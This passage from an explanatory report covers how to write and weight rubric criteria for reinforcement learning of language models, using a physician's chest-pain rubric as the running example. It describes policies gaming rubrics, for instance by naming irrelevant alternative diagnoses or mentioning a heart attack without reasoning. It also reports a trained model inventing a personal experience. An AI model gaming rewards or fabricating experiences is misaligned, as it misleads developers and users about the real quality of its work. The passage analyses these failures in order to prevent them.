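| Alternative not considered | 4 of 12 approved | 0 of 8 approved |

Here, a guideline raises approval from 83% to 100% among diagnoses that consider the alternative, and from 0% to 33% among those that do not. The first table hid much of this effect because guidelines appeared more often in the second group. This is called confounding, where the effect of one feature distorts the apparent effect of another. It can also work in the opposite direction. In another breakdown with the same totals, guidelines lower approval in both groups. To tell these possibilities apart, the analyst has to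 compare diagnoses that are alike in one feature and differ in the other.

Some ways of calculating weights skip this comparison. *Capturing judgement strategies in risk assessments with improved quality of clinical information*, a study of nurses, calculates a cue's weight by dividing the strength of its correlation with the nurse's judgement by the sum of those strengths for all cues. The formula is simple, but a cue that usually appears alongside an influential one will receive some of the weight that belongs to the influential cue.

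Features that nobody recorded are harder to deal with. Writers who consider a heart attack may also read the heart tracing more carefully, and the physician may be responding to the careful reading. Rewarding the mention of a heart attack would then teach the policy to add the mention without reading the tracing more carefully. The developer can test this by preparing two versions of one diagnosis that differ only in whether they rule out a heart attack, and showing both to the physician among other cases. With 40 verdicts, an analyst who tries dozens of features will also find a few that match her approvals by luck.

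The physician may also have meant that guidelines ought to be decisive. The developer then has to choose between how she judges and how she thinks she should judge. Her verdicts are better evidence of what she approves, but they may also reflect habits she would disown, such as a liking for confident prose. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) cites research in which people sometimes preferred assertive or grammatical answers to truthful ones. Inferring criteria from verdicts copies such habits into the criteria, but the physician can then see them in writing and remove them.

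Counting approvals works only after someone has chosen which features to count. Findeis and colleagues automate that choice too. They start with pairs of answers and a record of which answer people preferred, and look for a short list of principles from which a language model can reconstruct the preferences. Their method has five steps:

1. A language model reads each pair and proposes principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output".
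2. Software groups principles with similar meanings.
3. It keeps one principle from each group, chosen at random.
4. A language model applies each remaining principle to all the pairs, and software counts how often the result matches the human choice.
5. The method discards principles that do not help or that rarely apply, and keeps those with the most correct choices after subtracting the incorrect ones.

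In one test, the researchers reversed people's choices on 65 pairs of answers, so that the answer people had rejected counted as better. The principles inferred from these pairs raised GPT-4o's agreement with reversed choices on new pairs from 27% to 66%, which shows that a short list can convey preferences the model didn't already follow. With people's original choices, GPT-4o did about as well without the principles as with them, because its choices already matched most of theirs. Agreement in that case is weak evidence that the principles describe people's reasons.

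Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that their lists lose information and that different lists can fit the same choices. In the chest-pain case, "considers the dangerous alternative" and "reads the heart tracing carefully" might fit equally well. In medicine, the final step could also remove a criterion about a rare emergency, because by default it discards any principle that applies to less than 10% of the pairs.

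### Correcting a model's draft

The physician may not need to write good criteria if she can recognise them. She may be unable to come up with "rules out the alternative that would kill the patient soonest" but see that it is what she wanted when she reads it. This partly addresses the worry about tacit knowledge, since recognising a criterion is easier for an expert than recalling and composing one.

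Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) built EvalGen, a tool in which a language model suggests criteria for checking another model's output. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, they report on nine software practitioners who tried it, mainly to check lists of names that a model had extracted from 100 tweets. Eight were pleasantly surprised that the suggestions matched the criteria they wanted. One of them said that thinking up such checks usually gave them writer's block.

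ByteDance used this approach on a larger scale for *Xpertbench* (2026), a test with 1,346 professional tasks. A leading model drafted a rubric from each task and an expert's reference answer. The expert who set the task, or another expert, then developed the draft into usually 15 to 40 detailed criteria and gave each a weight. At least one more expert in the field reviewed every criterion, and senior experts checked the rubrics for about 30% of the tasks.

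The experts' corrections matter because the drafts can be poor. Dhole had a 14-billion-parameter model write rubrics for HealthBench conversations and compared them with the physicians' own. Without examples, the model's rubrics matched the physicians' poorly and missed much of the clinical detail. They came closer when the model was first given physicians' rubrics for similar questions. Similarity to the physicians' rubrics is an imperfect measure of quality, since two good physicians might also write different rubrics for the same conversation.

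Asking the physician to recognize her criteria in a draft also has a weakness. If Nisbett and Wilson are right that people pick explanations for their plausibility, she may accept a well-worded criterion as her reason even though it played no part in her verdicts. Missing criteria are harder for her to catch than bad ones, because they give her nothing to object to. The developer can ask her to write a few criteria of her own before she sees the draft, and can later check whether the criteria she accepted predict her verdicts on diagnoses she has not yet read.

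### Criteria that change during grading

All four procedures become harder if the expert's criteria change while she works. Shankar and colleagues saw this happen and called it criteria drift. Their participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but had to grade outputs to find out what those criteria were.

Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output. The same five also reinterpreted existing criteria. For example, two of them had required every extracted name to be a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs they wanted to require this only of most names. One participant twice marked an output as bad just to stay consistent with earlier grades, so a consistent set of grades can hide a change of mind. Another, who had started with the criteria, said the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples first.

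Drift can make an expert's criteria better or worse. A physician who reads several diagnoses that overlook a torn aorta may add a criterion about it, making explicit something she had always cared about. But if she reads several that give no reasons, she may get used to that and stop asking for reasons. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024), experts wrote criteria from their own knowledge and then saw model outputs. They then tended to add criteria about formatting and readability, and the researchers could not say how much of this was a real change in standards and how much was a reaction to those particular outputs.

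Zhang and colleagues tested whether researchers' judgments changed over time. They had 63 researchers each rate seven ideas in each of two rounds, typically about three weeks apart, and included the same human-written idea in both rounds without telling them. The researchers' first and second overall ratings of that idea agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.586, where 1 is perfect agreement. The average rating rose by 0.44 points out of 10, which could have been chance. The weights of the eight qualities in the overall ratings did not change significantly.

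Zhang and colleagues conclude that the researchers in their study kept their priorities while their standards drifted. Random inconsistency would explain the evidence about as well, because the study measured drift from two ratings of a single idea by each person. The study also supplied the eight qualities in advance, so participants could not add new ones. People adding new criteria was half of what Shankar and colleagues had observed.

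Either way, unstable ratings can mislead a developer. Between the rounds, Zhang and colleagues adjusted an AI evaluator to match the first set of ratings and used it to choose the AI-generated ideas for the second. These scored 0.29 points higher than the first round's AI-generated ideas. The researchers compared this with the repeated human-written idea, whose score rose by 0.44 points, so the higher scores were not good evidence of progress. A developer who asks the physician to grade new diagnoses can make the same comparison by including a few she has already graded.

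## Writing each criterion as a rule or a standard

Once the physician has decided what she wants from a diagnosis, she has to choose how precisely to word each criterion. Her most important one was that the diagnosis should rule out the dangerous alternative. To apply it to every patient with chest pain, she could write "names at least two diagnoses other than its conclusion" or "adequately considers the alternatives".

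A judge can check the wording about two diagnoses by counting. To apply the wording with "adequately", the judge has to decide which alternatives matter for this patient and how much attention they deserve. Lawyers would call the first wording a rule, because its author decides what it requires before any case arises, and the second a standard, because it leaves part of that decision to whoever applies it.

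*The Politics of Legalism* (Braithwaite and Braithwaite, 1995) defines a rule as a requirement to do a particular thing in a given circumstance, and a standard as a value, goal or outcome that leaves open how to achieve it. A speed limit of 60 is a rule, and a duty to drive with reasonable care is a standard. Many legal texts mix the two, and so does the physician's rubric for the chest-pain case. Its criterion "Explains why the findings do not fit a heart attack" specifies which disease the diagnosis must discuss, but leaves the judge to decide what counts as an explanation.

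People may also enforce a different rule from the written one. Braithwaite and Braithwaite point out that where the speed limit is 60, police may ignore anything up to about 65, unless the driver is contemptuous or they want to stop the car for another reason. A developer can't tell how consistently a judge will apply a criterion from its precision alone.

### How a rule misses its purpose

Frederick Schauer, a legal philosopher, explained in *Playing by the Rules* (1991) why even a sensible rule gives the wrong result in some cases. Someone writing a rule picks a simple feature that usually accompanies what they care about. In Schauer's example, a restaurant bans dogs because dogs annoy customers. The ban is over-inclusive (it covers cases outside its purpose) because it keeps out a quiet dog that would annoy nobody. It is also under-inclusive because it does nothing about a customer who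 shouts.

The rule "Names at least two diagnoses other than its conclusion" can pass a written diagnosis that the physician would reject and fail one that the physician would approve. A diagnosis of pericarditis would pass if it added that shingles and a cracked rib can also cause chest pain, even if nothing in the chart suggested either and it never mentioned a heart attack. A diagnosis that used the heart tracing and blood tests to rule out a heart attack would fail if it named no other alternative, even in a case where no other was worth discussing.

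Schauer thought that following a rule means sometimes accepting results that don't serve its purpose. If a judge may set the wording aside whenever it doesn't serve the purpose, the judge is deciding by the purpose and the rule is only advice. A developer therefore has to tell the judge whether to keep to the wording. Asking the judge to follow the spirit of the rule brings back the discretion that the developer wrote the rule to remove.

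More detail can reduce both kinds of error. In *Rules Versus Standards*, the legal economist Kaplow (1992) separates how detailed a law is from when someone supplies the detail. Lawmakers supply the detail of a rule before people act, while a court supplies the detail of a standard afterwards, so a rule can be intricate and a court can apply a standard crudely. The physician could write a more detailed rule: "Discusses a heart attack, a torn aorta and a blood clot in the lung, and gives a finding that makes each one unlikely." That would catch the diagnosis that mentions only shingles and a cracked rib, but it would take longer to write and still miss a rarer emergency such as a ruptured oesophagus.

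### When a rule repays the cost of writing it

Kaplow argues on economic grounds that rules usually take more work to write and standards take more work to apply. Whoever writes a rule has to work out the right answer in advance for every kind of case, while a standard leaves somebody to work it out each time a case comes up. A rule therefore makes more sense when people will use it often.

In an invented example, a rule takes 100 hours of expert time to write and 0.01 hours (36 seconds) to apply to one answer. A standard takes 10 hours to write and 0.05 hours (3 minutes) to apply. After *n* answers, the total costs in hours are:

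rule = 100 + 0.01*n*

standard = 10 + 0.05*n*

The rule takes 90 hours more than the standard at the start and saves 0.04 hours on each answer, so the two take the same total time at 90 ÷ 0.04 = 2,250 answers.

Suppose each wrong verdict also does as much damage as losing an hour of expert time, and the rule produces wrong verdicts 3 percentage points more often than the standard. This adds the equivalent of 0.03 hours to the average time needed to apply the rule, which now saves only 0.01 hours per answer and breaks even at 9,000 answers. At 4 percentage points the saving disappears, and the rule never makes up for the time spent writing it. The standard could also be the less accurate form, for instance if judges disagree about what "adequately" means. The table shows how much the result depends on errors.

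| Difference in errors | Rule, hours per answer | Standard, hours per answer | Rule breaks even after |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01 | 0.05 | 2,250 answers |
| Rule errs 3 points more often | 0.04 | 0.05 | 9,000 answers |
| Rule errs 4 points more often | 0.05 | 0.05 | Never |
| Standard errs 3 points more often | 0.01 | 0.08 | 1,286 answers |

Training can reach these numbers quickly. If the policy writes 16 answers to each question, as in Gunjal and colleagues' study, a criterion that applies to every question is used more than 9,000 times in 563 questions.

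Kaplow (2012), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, also considers the effort required of people who must obey the law. They are more likely to comply if they can easily find out what a rule requires than if they must guess how a court will later interpret a standard. A policy, however, normally isn't shown the rubric and learns from the verdicts instead. If naming two other diagnoses always earns credit, the policy is likely to learn quickly to name two, whether or not they are relevant.

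Over-inclusion does more damage in training than in marking a fixed set of answers, because the policy learns to write more of whatever passes, and a loophole that few answers used at the start can become common. In the example, the rule's error rate may be 3 percentage points higher than the standard's in the first week and 10 points higher a month later. A developer who calculated the break-even point from the first week's answers would then have chosen the wrong form.

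### The case for each form

Legal scholars have also argued about rules and standards on grounds other than cost. *Form and Substance in Private Law Adjudication* (Kennedy, 1976), which draws mainly on contract law, argues that disputes over the form of law and disputes over its content are "aspects of a single conflict" with a long moral and political history. One of its examples is a rule that nobody under 21 can make a binding contract. The rule exists to protect people too immature to look after their own interests, but some people of 20 are mature and some of 30 are not. An official who assessed each person's maturity could avoid both mistakes, but could also favour people for bad reasons, and nobody could be sure in advance whether a contract would hold.

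Kathleen Sullivan showed in *The Justices of Rules and Standards* (1992) that both rules and standards can be defended as fair. Defenders of rules say it is fair to treat everyone who shares a stated feature the same way, because this leaves less room for bias. Defenders of standards reply that it is fair to treat people alike when they are alike in the ways that matter, which a stated feature may not capture. Rules also let people plan, while standards make the decision-maker think about the law's purpose and give reasons.

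Rules need less agreement than standards, which is the most useful part of this debate for someone writing a rubric. Braithwaite and Braithwaite report that Kennedy and another legal scholar, Mark Kelman, thought standards depend on the hope that people can reach a moral consensus by discussion. Without that consensus, a decision about what is "reasonable" may express only the taste or self-interest of whoever makes it. Two physicians with different views of good medicine can still agree on whether a diagnosis names two alternatives, as a rule might require.

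"Adequately considers the alternatives" may therefore work well among physicians who trained in the same department and discuss their cases every week. Medical training alone does not guarantee that graders will agree, as disagreements among the physicians who graded HealthBench responses showed. A language model used as a grader also lacks the shared understanding that physicians develop in their weekly discussions.

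### Consistency in nursing-home inspections

Braithwaite and Braithwaite expected rules to produce more consistent verdicts than standards when they began comparing nursing-home inspections in several countries. Australia had introduced 31 broad standards in 1987, including ones about a "homelike environment" and staff respecting residents' dignity. Most American inspectors were checking more than a thousand federal and state regulations. The researchers were rather embarrassed by the Australian standards and told American regulators that these were only a start.

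To test the Australian standards, an experienced nurse inspected each of about 50 homes in two states at the same time as a government team of two or three, and neither told the other what they thought. For each standard, the nurse and the team chose between "met", "action required" and "urgent action required". They gave the same rating for "homelike environment" in 88% of homes, and in 94% after comparing notes. Their total scores for the homes had a reliability coefficient of 0.93, where 1 means perfectly consistent. The full report on the study, Braithwaite, Braithwaite and colleagues' *The Reliability and Validity of Nursing Home Services* (1991), raised doubts about some of the standards but found very strong support for their reliability in general.

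American studies had found much less agreement about which regulations a home had broken.

| American study | Who inspected | Agreement on violations |
|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin, 20 homes | State and federal inspectors, about a month apart | Both cited 8% of all the violations that either cited |
| New York and Massachusetts, 13 homes | State and independent teams, at the same time | Both cited 58% of all the violations that either cited |
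| Tennessee, 21 homes | Two state teams, a day apart | The later team cited 25% of the regulations that the earlier team had cited |

These percentages are not directly comparable with the Australian 88%, which includes homes that both sides rated as meeting the standard. The American figures cover only violations and leave out regulations where both teams found nothing wrong. For example, if two teams check the same 500 regulations and each cites 20 violations, 5 of which are the same, they agree on 5 of the 35 different violations cited, or 14%. But they reach the same verdict on 470 of the 500 regulations, or 94%.

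Braithwaite and Braithwaite considered a related objection, that Australian inspectors agreed so often only because most homes met most standards. They found that on 12 of the 31 standards, fewer than half the homes complied, and that the nurse and the team agreed as readily about problems as about success. This is good evidence that Australian inspectors were consistent, but it doesn't make the two countries' figures comparable. The Australian result also holds only within a state, and Braithwaite and Braithwaite suspected that inspectors from different states would disagree much more.

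Their observations of 103 inspections are better evidence that the long American list caused trouble. No inspector could keep a thousand regulations in mind. One said that they used about 10% of them repeatedly and never cited most of the rest. Nurses tended to find nursing violations, and pharmacists pharmacy violations. Many inspectors formed a general impression that something was wrong and then looked for a regulation to cite. The same problem could produce one, two or three violations, depending on how hard they looked. The team leader then ticked "met" for every other regulation, usually without reading it. Each new regulation was meant to limit inspectors' discretion, but a longer list gave them more regulations to choose from.

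Australian teams could discuss all 31 standards. For each one, they listed the evidence for and against, went back for more if they did not have enough, and explained their ratings to the home's managers. Of the directors of nursing, 93% had attended a course on the standards, and when 410 of them rated their own homes, they agreed with the inspectors 92% of the time on average. Because the broad wording came with so much training and discussion, the study can't show how consistently inspectors would have applied the same wording without them.

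The inspectors' difficulties apply only partly to a language model. A judge that receives one criterion at a time can't forget the others. One that receives a long rubric all at once might behave more like the American inspectors, forming an overall impression and fitting its verdicts to that impression. A developer can test for this by comparing the verdicts from the two methods. The warning about different states applies more directly. Two runs of the same judge may agree on what "adequately" means because they share the same training, and both may disagree with the physician.

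### What changes when a language model applies the criterion

In the break-even example, the standard was expensive to apply because an expert had to think about each answer for three minutes, but a language model can reach a verdict in seconds. Suppose applying the rule to an answer costs as much as 0.0001 hours of expert time, applying the standard costs as much as 0.0002 hours, and the writing costs stay the same. If both forms are equally accurate, the rule breaks even only after 900,000 answers.

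The choice then depends almost entirely on accuracy. If the standard produces wrong verdicts 3 percentage points more often than the rule, the rule breaks even after about 3,000 answers. If the rule is even 1 point less accurate than the standard, it never breaks even. A developer who uses a language model as the judge should therefore spend less time comparing the costs of applying the two forms and more time finding out which one makes the judge agree with the physician more often.

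The calculation also favours writing specific criteria for individual questions. A physician writing a rubric for one patient has seen the case but not the policy's answers. She knows that a heart attack is the danger to exclude, so she can name it without having to foresee every other cause of chest pain. If naming it takes six minutes more than reusing a general standard, and prevents one wrong verdict in a hundred, the extra work is justified within ten answers. Across 20,000 questions, though, six extra minutes each add up to 2,000 hours of expert time.

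In *Law Informs Code*, the legal scholar Nay (2023) gives a reason to write a criterion as a standard when it has to cover unforeseen cases. He compares an AI developer to a party to a contract, who can't foresee every contingency in the relationship. Training covers only a small sample of the situations a system may meet, so if-then rules written beforehand can't direct it reliably in all of them. Legal standards help people develop shared expectations and extend them to new situations. Nay proposes that AI systems learn from legal texts and decisions, partly because a court, or failing that a legal expert, can settle what the law requires in a disputed case.

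His argument shows that a standard in a rubric usually lacks precedents. Courts have decided many cases about what counts as reasonable care, and lawyers can study those decisions. No such decisions exist for "adequately considers the alternatives" unless the developer asks the physician to make them. Without them, the judge model has only the rubric and whatever it learned in training about how people use such words.

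Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, describe what can happen next. In their account, ambiguity collapse occurs when a language model meets a term with several legitimate interpretations and settles on one, bypassing the discussion through which people would normally work out its meaning. They distinguish two ways in which a term can be open:

- An ambiguous term has several separate meanings. "Harmful", for example, can refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm.
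- A vague term has one meaning with an unclear boundary, as "tall" does.

"Adequately considers the alternatives" is ambiguous and also leaves borderline cases. It might mean considering them well enough to treat this patient safely tonight, or well enough for a colleague to follow the whole argument. The physician can remove the ambiguity by saying she means safe treatment, but some diagnoses will still be borderline. For example, "A heart attack is unlikely given the tracing" gives a reason, but a thin one. A judge that can answer only yes or no must choose a cutoff that the physician never set, and its verdict doesn't show that the case was close.

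People often settle the meaning of open terms too, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues think language models differ because one model's reading applies at enormous scale, people tend to treat its output as final, and there is usually no identifiable person to question and no procedure for appeal. Training on rubrics fits this description well. If the judge takes "considers" to mean "mentions", it may apply that reading to hundreds of thousands of answers, and the policy will learn to mention a heart attack without explaining anything, while the developer sees only that the rubric scores are rising.

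Using several judges exposes some of these differences. Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite an experiment by He and colleagues, who asked a panel of language models to apply principles from Anthropic's constitutional training. In 85% of scenarios, the models disagreed about what benefits humanity. He and colleagues treated this as inconsistency and proposed tighter wording or restrictions on how models interpret the principles. Gur-Arieh and colleagues object that reasonable people disagree about this too, and that unanimous models might be more worrying because they would give the false impression that only one answer was defensible.

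This objection applies to some rubric criteria more than others. The physician probably meant something fairly definite by "adequately", even if she did not write it down, and a judge that reads it differently is mistaken. Better wording or a few examples may correct the mistake. But if cardiologists disagree about how much testing justifies ruling out a heart attack, no wording can reveal the correct answer. The developer then has to choose whose view to reward, or leave the matter out of the reward. Gur-Arieh and colleagues offer a conceptual argument and do not measure how often either situation arises. They also accept that models often need to choose one interpretation to be useful.

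They credit Dave Willner's work on content moderation for a practical way to find the difficult cases. A model applies several paraphrases of the same policy to one case. If the verdicts differ, the system marks the case as borderline and sends it to the people who wrote the policy. In the chest-pain example, the judge could check separately whether a diagnosis "adequately considers", "gives sufficient attention to" and "properly addresses" the alternatives. The physician would read only the diagnoses on which the verdicts differ. This method will not catch a judge that misreads all three paraphrases in the same way, so she should also read a few diagnoses on which the verdicts agree.

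AI companies have made different choices between rules and standards. The yes-or-no propositions that Mu and colleagues wrote at OpenAI are close to rules. Anthropic leans towards judgement in its constitution, published in January 2026, which sets out how its Claude models should think and behave. The company acknowledges that rules are more predictable and transparent, make violations easier to spot, and make a model harder to manipulate. But people writing rules do not foresee every situation, and a model can do harm by following a rule rigidly when doing so does not serve the rule's purpose. Anthropic therefore generally prefers to cultivate good judgement and to explain the rules it does impose. It keeps absolute prohibitions for a few extreme harms, such as helping someone build weapons capable of mass casualties, where a mistake would be so harmful that predictability matters more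 than flexibility.

Anthropic also warns that training a model to follow a narrow rule can affect its behavior more broadly. If Claude were trained always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this didn't help the person, it might learn more generally to put protecting itself before meeting people's needs. The physician's rule might carry a similar risk. A policy rewarded for listing shingles and a cracked rib might learn to include alternatives in a diagnosis just for show, even in cases the rubric doesn't cover.

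Mu and colleagues wrote their propositions for a model that grades answers, while the constitution describes how Claude itself should act. The policy learns from what the judge rewards, so a rule too crude for the policy to follow is also too crude for the judge to apply without further criteria. This limits how far a developer can combine the two approaches by giving the judge narrow rules and letting the policy learn judgement from the judge's verdicts.

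### Choosing the form of a criterion

A developer working with the physician could choose the form of each criterion as follows.

1. **Write down the purpose.** The physician says in one sentence what the criterion is for, as she would to a new colleague. For her essential criterion, this might be: "Nobody should go home with an untreated emergency because the doctor stopped looking too early."

2. **Name whatever the case already settles.** If the rubric covers one patient, she names the heart attack. If it covers all patients with chest pain, she considers whether a short list of dangers would cover most of them.

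3. **Try to defeat the rule.** She drafts the best rule she can, then writes one bad diagnosis that passes it and one good diagnosis that fails it. If a small change fixes both, she makes the change. If each repair creates new exceptions, she should probably use a standard, since a judge may also misapply a criterion with many conditions.

4. **Compare the two forms on real answers.** The judge applies the rule and the standard to the same few dozen diagnoses, which the physician has already marked. She counts wrong passes and wrong failures separately, because passing a diagnosis that overlooks a heart attack may do far more damage than failing a sound one.

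5. **Estimate the number of uses.** The developer puts the error rates and the expected number of answers into the break-even calculation. With a language model as the judge, the more accurate form will usually win unless the criterion has very few uses.

6. **Give a standard some content.** If the standard wins, the physician defines its ambiguous terms and adds examples from both sides of the line, with her reasons. "Gives a finding from the chart that makes a heart attack unlikely" could pass, and "a heart attack seems unlikely" could fail. The judge states its reason before each verdict, and she reads the cases in which paraphrases produce different verdicts.

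7. **Check the chosen form again during training.** The policy may find ways to pass that were rare in the first sample. If it starts to cite irrelevant findings from the chart just to satisfy the criterion, the physician can mark a new sample and repeat the comparison.

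## Turning verdicts on criteria into a reward

Once the physician has settled the wording of her criteria, the judge can check any diagnosis against them. But training needs a single number for each diagnosis, and a poor formula for combining the verdicts can reward a diagnosis she would reject, even if every verdict is right.

In each training round, the judge checks the policy's answers to a question, the formula turns the judge's verdicts into a score for each answer, and the training algorithm compares the scores.

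### Adding up the verdicts

The usual formula is a weighted sum. Gunjal and colleagues, who introduced the importance labels in the physician's rubric, write it as:

rubric score = total weight of the criteria met ÷ total weight of all criteria

Dividing by the total weight keeps every score between 0 and 1, so scores from long and short rubrics are comparable. They set the weights by hand at 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls. The physician's rubric has one criterion of each type, so its weights total 2.9. Suppose the policy writes four diagnoses of her patient with chest pain.

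| Diagnosis | Rules out a heart attack (1.0) | Cites the deciding finding (0.7) | States its uncertainty (0.3) | Contradicts nothing in the chart (0.9) | Rubric score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | 2.6 ÷ 2.9 = 0.897 |
| B | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1.9 ÷ 2.9 = 0.655 |
| C | Yes | No | No | Yes | 1.9 ÷ 2.9 = 0.655 |
| D | No | Yes | Yes | No | 1.0 ÷ 2.9 = 0.345 |

B never mentions a heart attack, and the physician rejected the careless diagnosis for that omission. B still ties with C because the important and optional criteria together are worth as much as the essential one. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes this as a general problem with weighted sums, in which an answer that misses a critical criterion can make up the lost reward by meeting easier ones.

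Some rubrics describe faults directly and give them negative weights. The usual formula then becomes:

rubric score = (weight of merits present − weight of faults present) ÷ total weight of all merits

Any result below 0 counts as 0. If the physician rewrites her last criterion as "contradicts the chart", with a weight of −0.9, the four scores become 0.85, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.05. A rubric that lists only faults has no positive weight to divide by, so *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) starts the score at 1 and subtracts the fraction of the total penalty weight that the answer incurs.

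### Comparing answers to the same question

A score of 0.655 means little alone, because it might be excellent for a hard case and poor for an easy one. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024, therefore compares each answer with the others in its group:

advantage = (score − group average) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores

Xie and colleagues used the same comparison for single steps, but here it applies to whole answers. The four diagnoses average 0.638, with a standard deviation of 0.196. A therefore has an advantage of +1.32, B and C have +0.09 each, and D has −1.50.

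The algorithm then makes every token of an answer more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. It stops adjusting a token's probability once it has moved by more than a set proportion, often 20%, to keep one group of answers from changing the policy too much. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) notes that using the group average also means the developer doesn't have to train a separate network to estimate how good each answer should have been.

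B's advantage is small but positive, so this round makes the policy slightly more likely to write diagnoses that ignore a heart attack.

Rewriting the pitfall criterion doesn't help. It changes the scores, but the gaps between them keep the same proportions, so GRPO produces the same four advantages. The wording matters only when a score would fall below 0. For example, a diagnosis that contradicts the chart but states its uncertainty would earn 0.3 − 0.9 = −0.6, which counts as 0, the same score as a diagnosis that contradicts the chart and has no merits.

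Dividing by the standard deviation also makes the weights less meaningful. *GDPO* (2026) points out that GRPO can give the same advantages to a pair of answers with total rewards of 0 and 1 as to a pair with 0 and 2. In the chest-pain case, suppose one diagnosis meets every criterion and the other three fail only to state their uncertainty. The first then has an advantage of +1.73, higher than A's in the original group, for meeting an optional criterion, and would have the same advantage if that criterion had a weight of 0.03. A weight matters only relative to the weights of other criteria on which the answers in a group differ, and there are often few of those. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) found that 52% to 81% of criteria, depending on the data and the policy, received the same verdict for every answer in a group.

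*GDPO* proposes standardising each reward separately before adding them, so that different combinations of rewards are less likely to get the same advantage. With the physician's four criteria, this would separate B from C but put B ahead (0.22 against 0.01, before a final rescaling). The method penalises rarer failures more heavily, and in this group only C fails to cite the deciding finding, while two diagnoses fail to rule out a heart attack. A developer who breaks ties this way should check which answer ranks higher.

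### Making the essential criterion decisive

If the physician thinks that nothing else in an answer can make up for overlooking a heart attack, the developer can put a gate on that criterion, so that any answer that fails it scores 0 overall. A less drastic option is to give the essential criterion more weight than all the others combined. The other weights add up to 1.9, so a weight of 2.0 is enough. The table gives the rubric score under each scheme, with the advantage in brackets.

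| Diagnosis | Original weights | Gate | Essential weight of 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.897 (+1.32) | 0.897 (+1.28) | 0.923 (+1.27) |
| B | 0.655 (+0.09) | 0 (−0.98) | 0.487 (−0.46) |
| C | 0.655 (+0.09) | 0.655 (+0.67) | 0.744 (+0.56) |
| D | 0.345 (−1.50) | 0 (−0.98) | 0.256 (−1.37) |

Both changes put C well ahead of B and make B's advantage negative. But the gate creates a new tie between B and D, which both score 0 even though D also contradicts the chart.

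A gate causes more trouble when the policy rarely meets the essential criterion. If every diagnosis in a group fails it, all the scores are 0 and the policy learns nothing from that group. If one diagnosis in ten rules out a heart attack, the chance that none does is 66% in a group of four and 19% in a group of 16. If only one in fifty does, the chance for a group of 16 is 72%. Giving every failing diagnosis a 0 conflicts with two of the requirements that *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) sets for rewards used with GRPO: scores should differ whenever answers differ in quality, and they should preserve partial credit. A gate also makes the judge's mistakes more harmful, since one wrong verdict can reduce an excellent diagnosis's score to 0.

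The heavier weight avoids these problems and still ranks every diagnosis that rules out a heart attack above every one that does not. It works less well when a rubric has several essential criteria, because an answer could then make up for failing one by meeting another.

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) softens the gate by letting the judge give partial marks between 0 and 1. The score falls to 0 if any essential criterion gets less than 0.5, or if two or more get at least 0.5 but less than full marks. A diagnosis that gave a thin reason for excluding a heart attack could therefore keep its score if it fully met every other essential criterion. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) handles dependence between criteria more generally by linking them in a graph and adjusting the credit for each one according to the criteria it depends on. The physician might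 use this if she thought a diagnosis deserved little credit for stating its uncertainty when it had not considered the main danger.

*Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (Huang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) combines several such devices in a system with more than 10,000 rubrics, written by people, language models or both. An answer that fails a critical criterion, for instance by flattering the user's question or praising itself, can lose all other credit. Credit for any one quality levels off past a certain point, which encourages the policy to improve its weaker qualities too. The formula can also account for criteria that reinforce or undermine each other.

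The researchers trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model, on just over 5,000 examples, mostly to improve its writing and emotional understanding. Its average score on seven tests rose from 65.3 to 70.5, ahead of the much larger DeepSeek-V3 at 68.1. The researchers say the model kept its general abilities, and its averages on general knowledge and reasoning tests held roughly steady, but its scores fell from 63.0 to 60.4 on hard science questions and from 63.8 to 59.4 on programming. They report no comparison with a plain weighted sum, so it is unclear how much the special devices contributed.

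They found that rubrics for different kinds of work can conflict. Training only on creativity and empathy lowered scores on two measures of instruction following by about 6 points each, while training only on instruction following lowered scores on a measure of emotional intelligence by 2.2 points. They call this the seesaw effect, and reduced it by training on instruction following first and creative work afterwards.

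One of their examples also shows a consequence of omitting a criterion from a rubric. Asked when it had felt most alive, the original model replied that it has no personal experiences. The model trained on a rubric for plain, authentic-sounding narrative described a solo trek through the Swiss Alps. The style rubric they print has no criterion against making up personal experiences.

### Letting the judge give one overall score

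The developer can also let the judge combine the criteria. The judge reads the answer and the whole rubric, including the importance labels, and gives one rating from 1 to 10, which the developer rescales to between 0 and 1. Gunjal and colleagues call this implicit aggregation, and call the weighted sum explicit aggregation.

They compared the two in medicine and science, with about 20,000 questions in each field. Half of the medical questions concerned diagnosis. GPT-4o wrote the medical rubrics and o3-mini the scientific ones, both from reference answers, and the rubrics averaged 7.5 criteria each. In one example, a man weighing 65 kg has dangerously acidic blood and needs sodium bicarbonate. The standard formula gives 780 units, but the reference answer recommends only about 150 in the first four hours because correcting the acidity too fast can harm him. An answer earns credit for using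 the formula, recommending the lower dose and explaining why the two differ.

The policy was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and GPT-4o-mini acted as the judge. The researchers trained policies with GRPO on five kinds of reward:

- The judge rates the answer from 1 to 10 without a rubric.
- The judge rates the answer from 1 to 10 by comparing it with a reference answer.
- The judge applies four generic criteria, with equal weights, to every question.
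- The judge applies a rubric written for the question, and the weighted sum gives the score.
- The judge reads the rubric written for the question and gives an overall rating.

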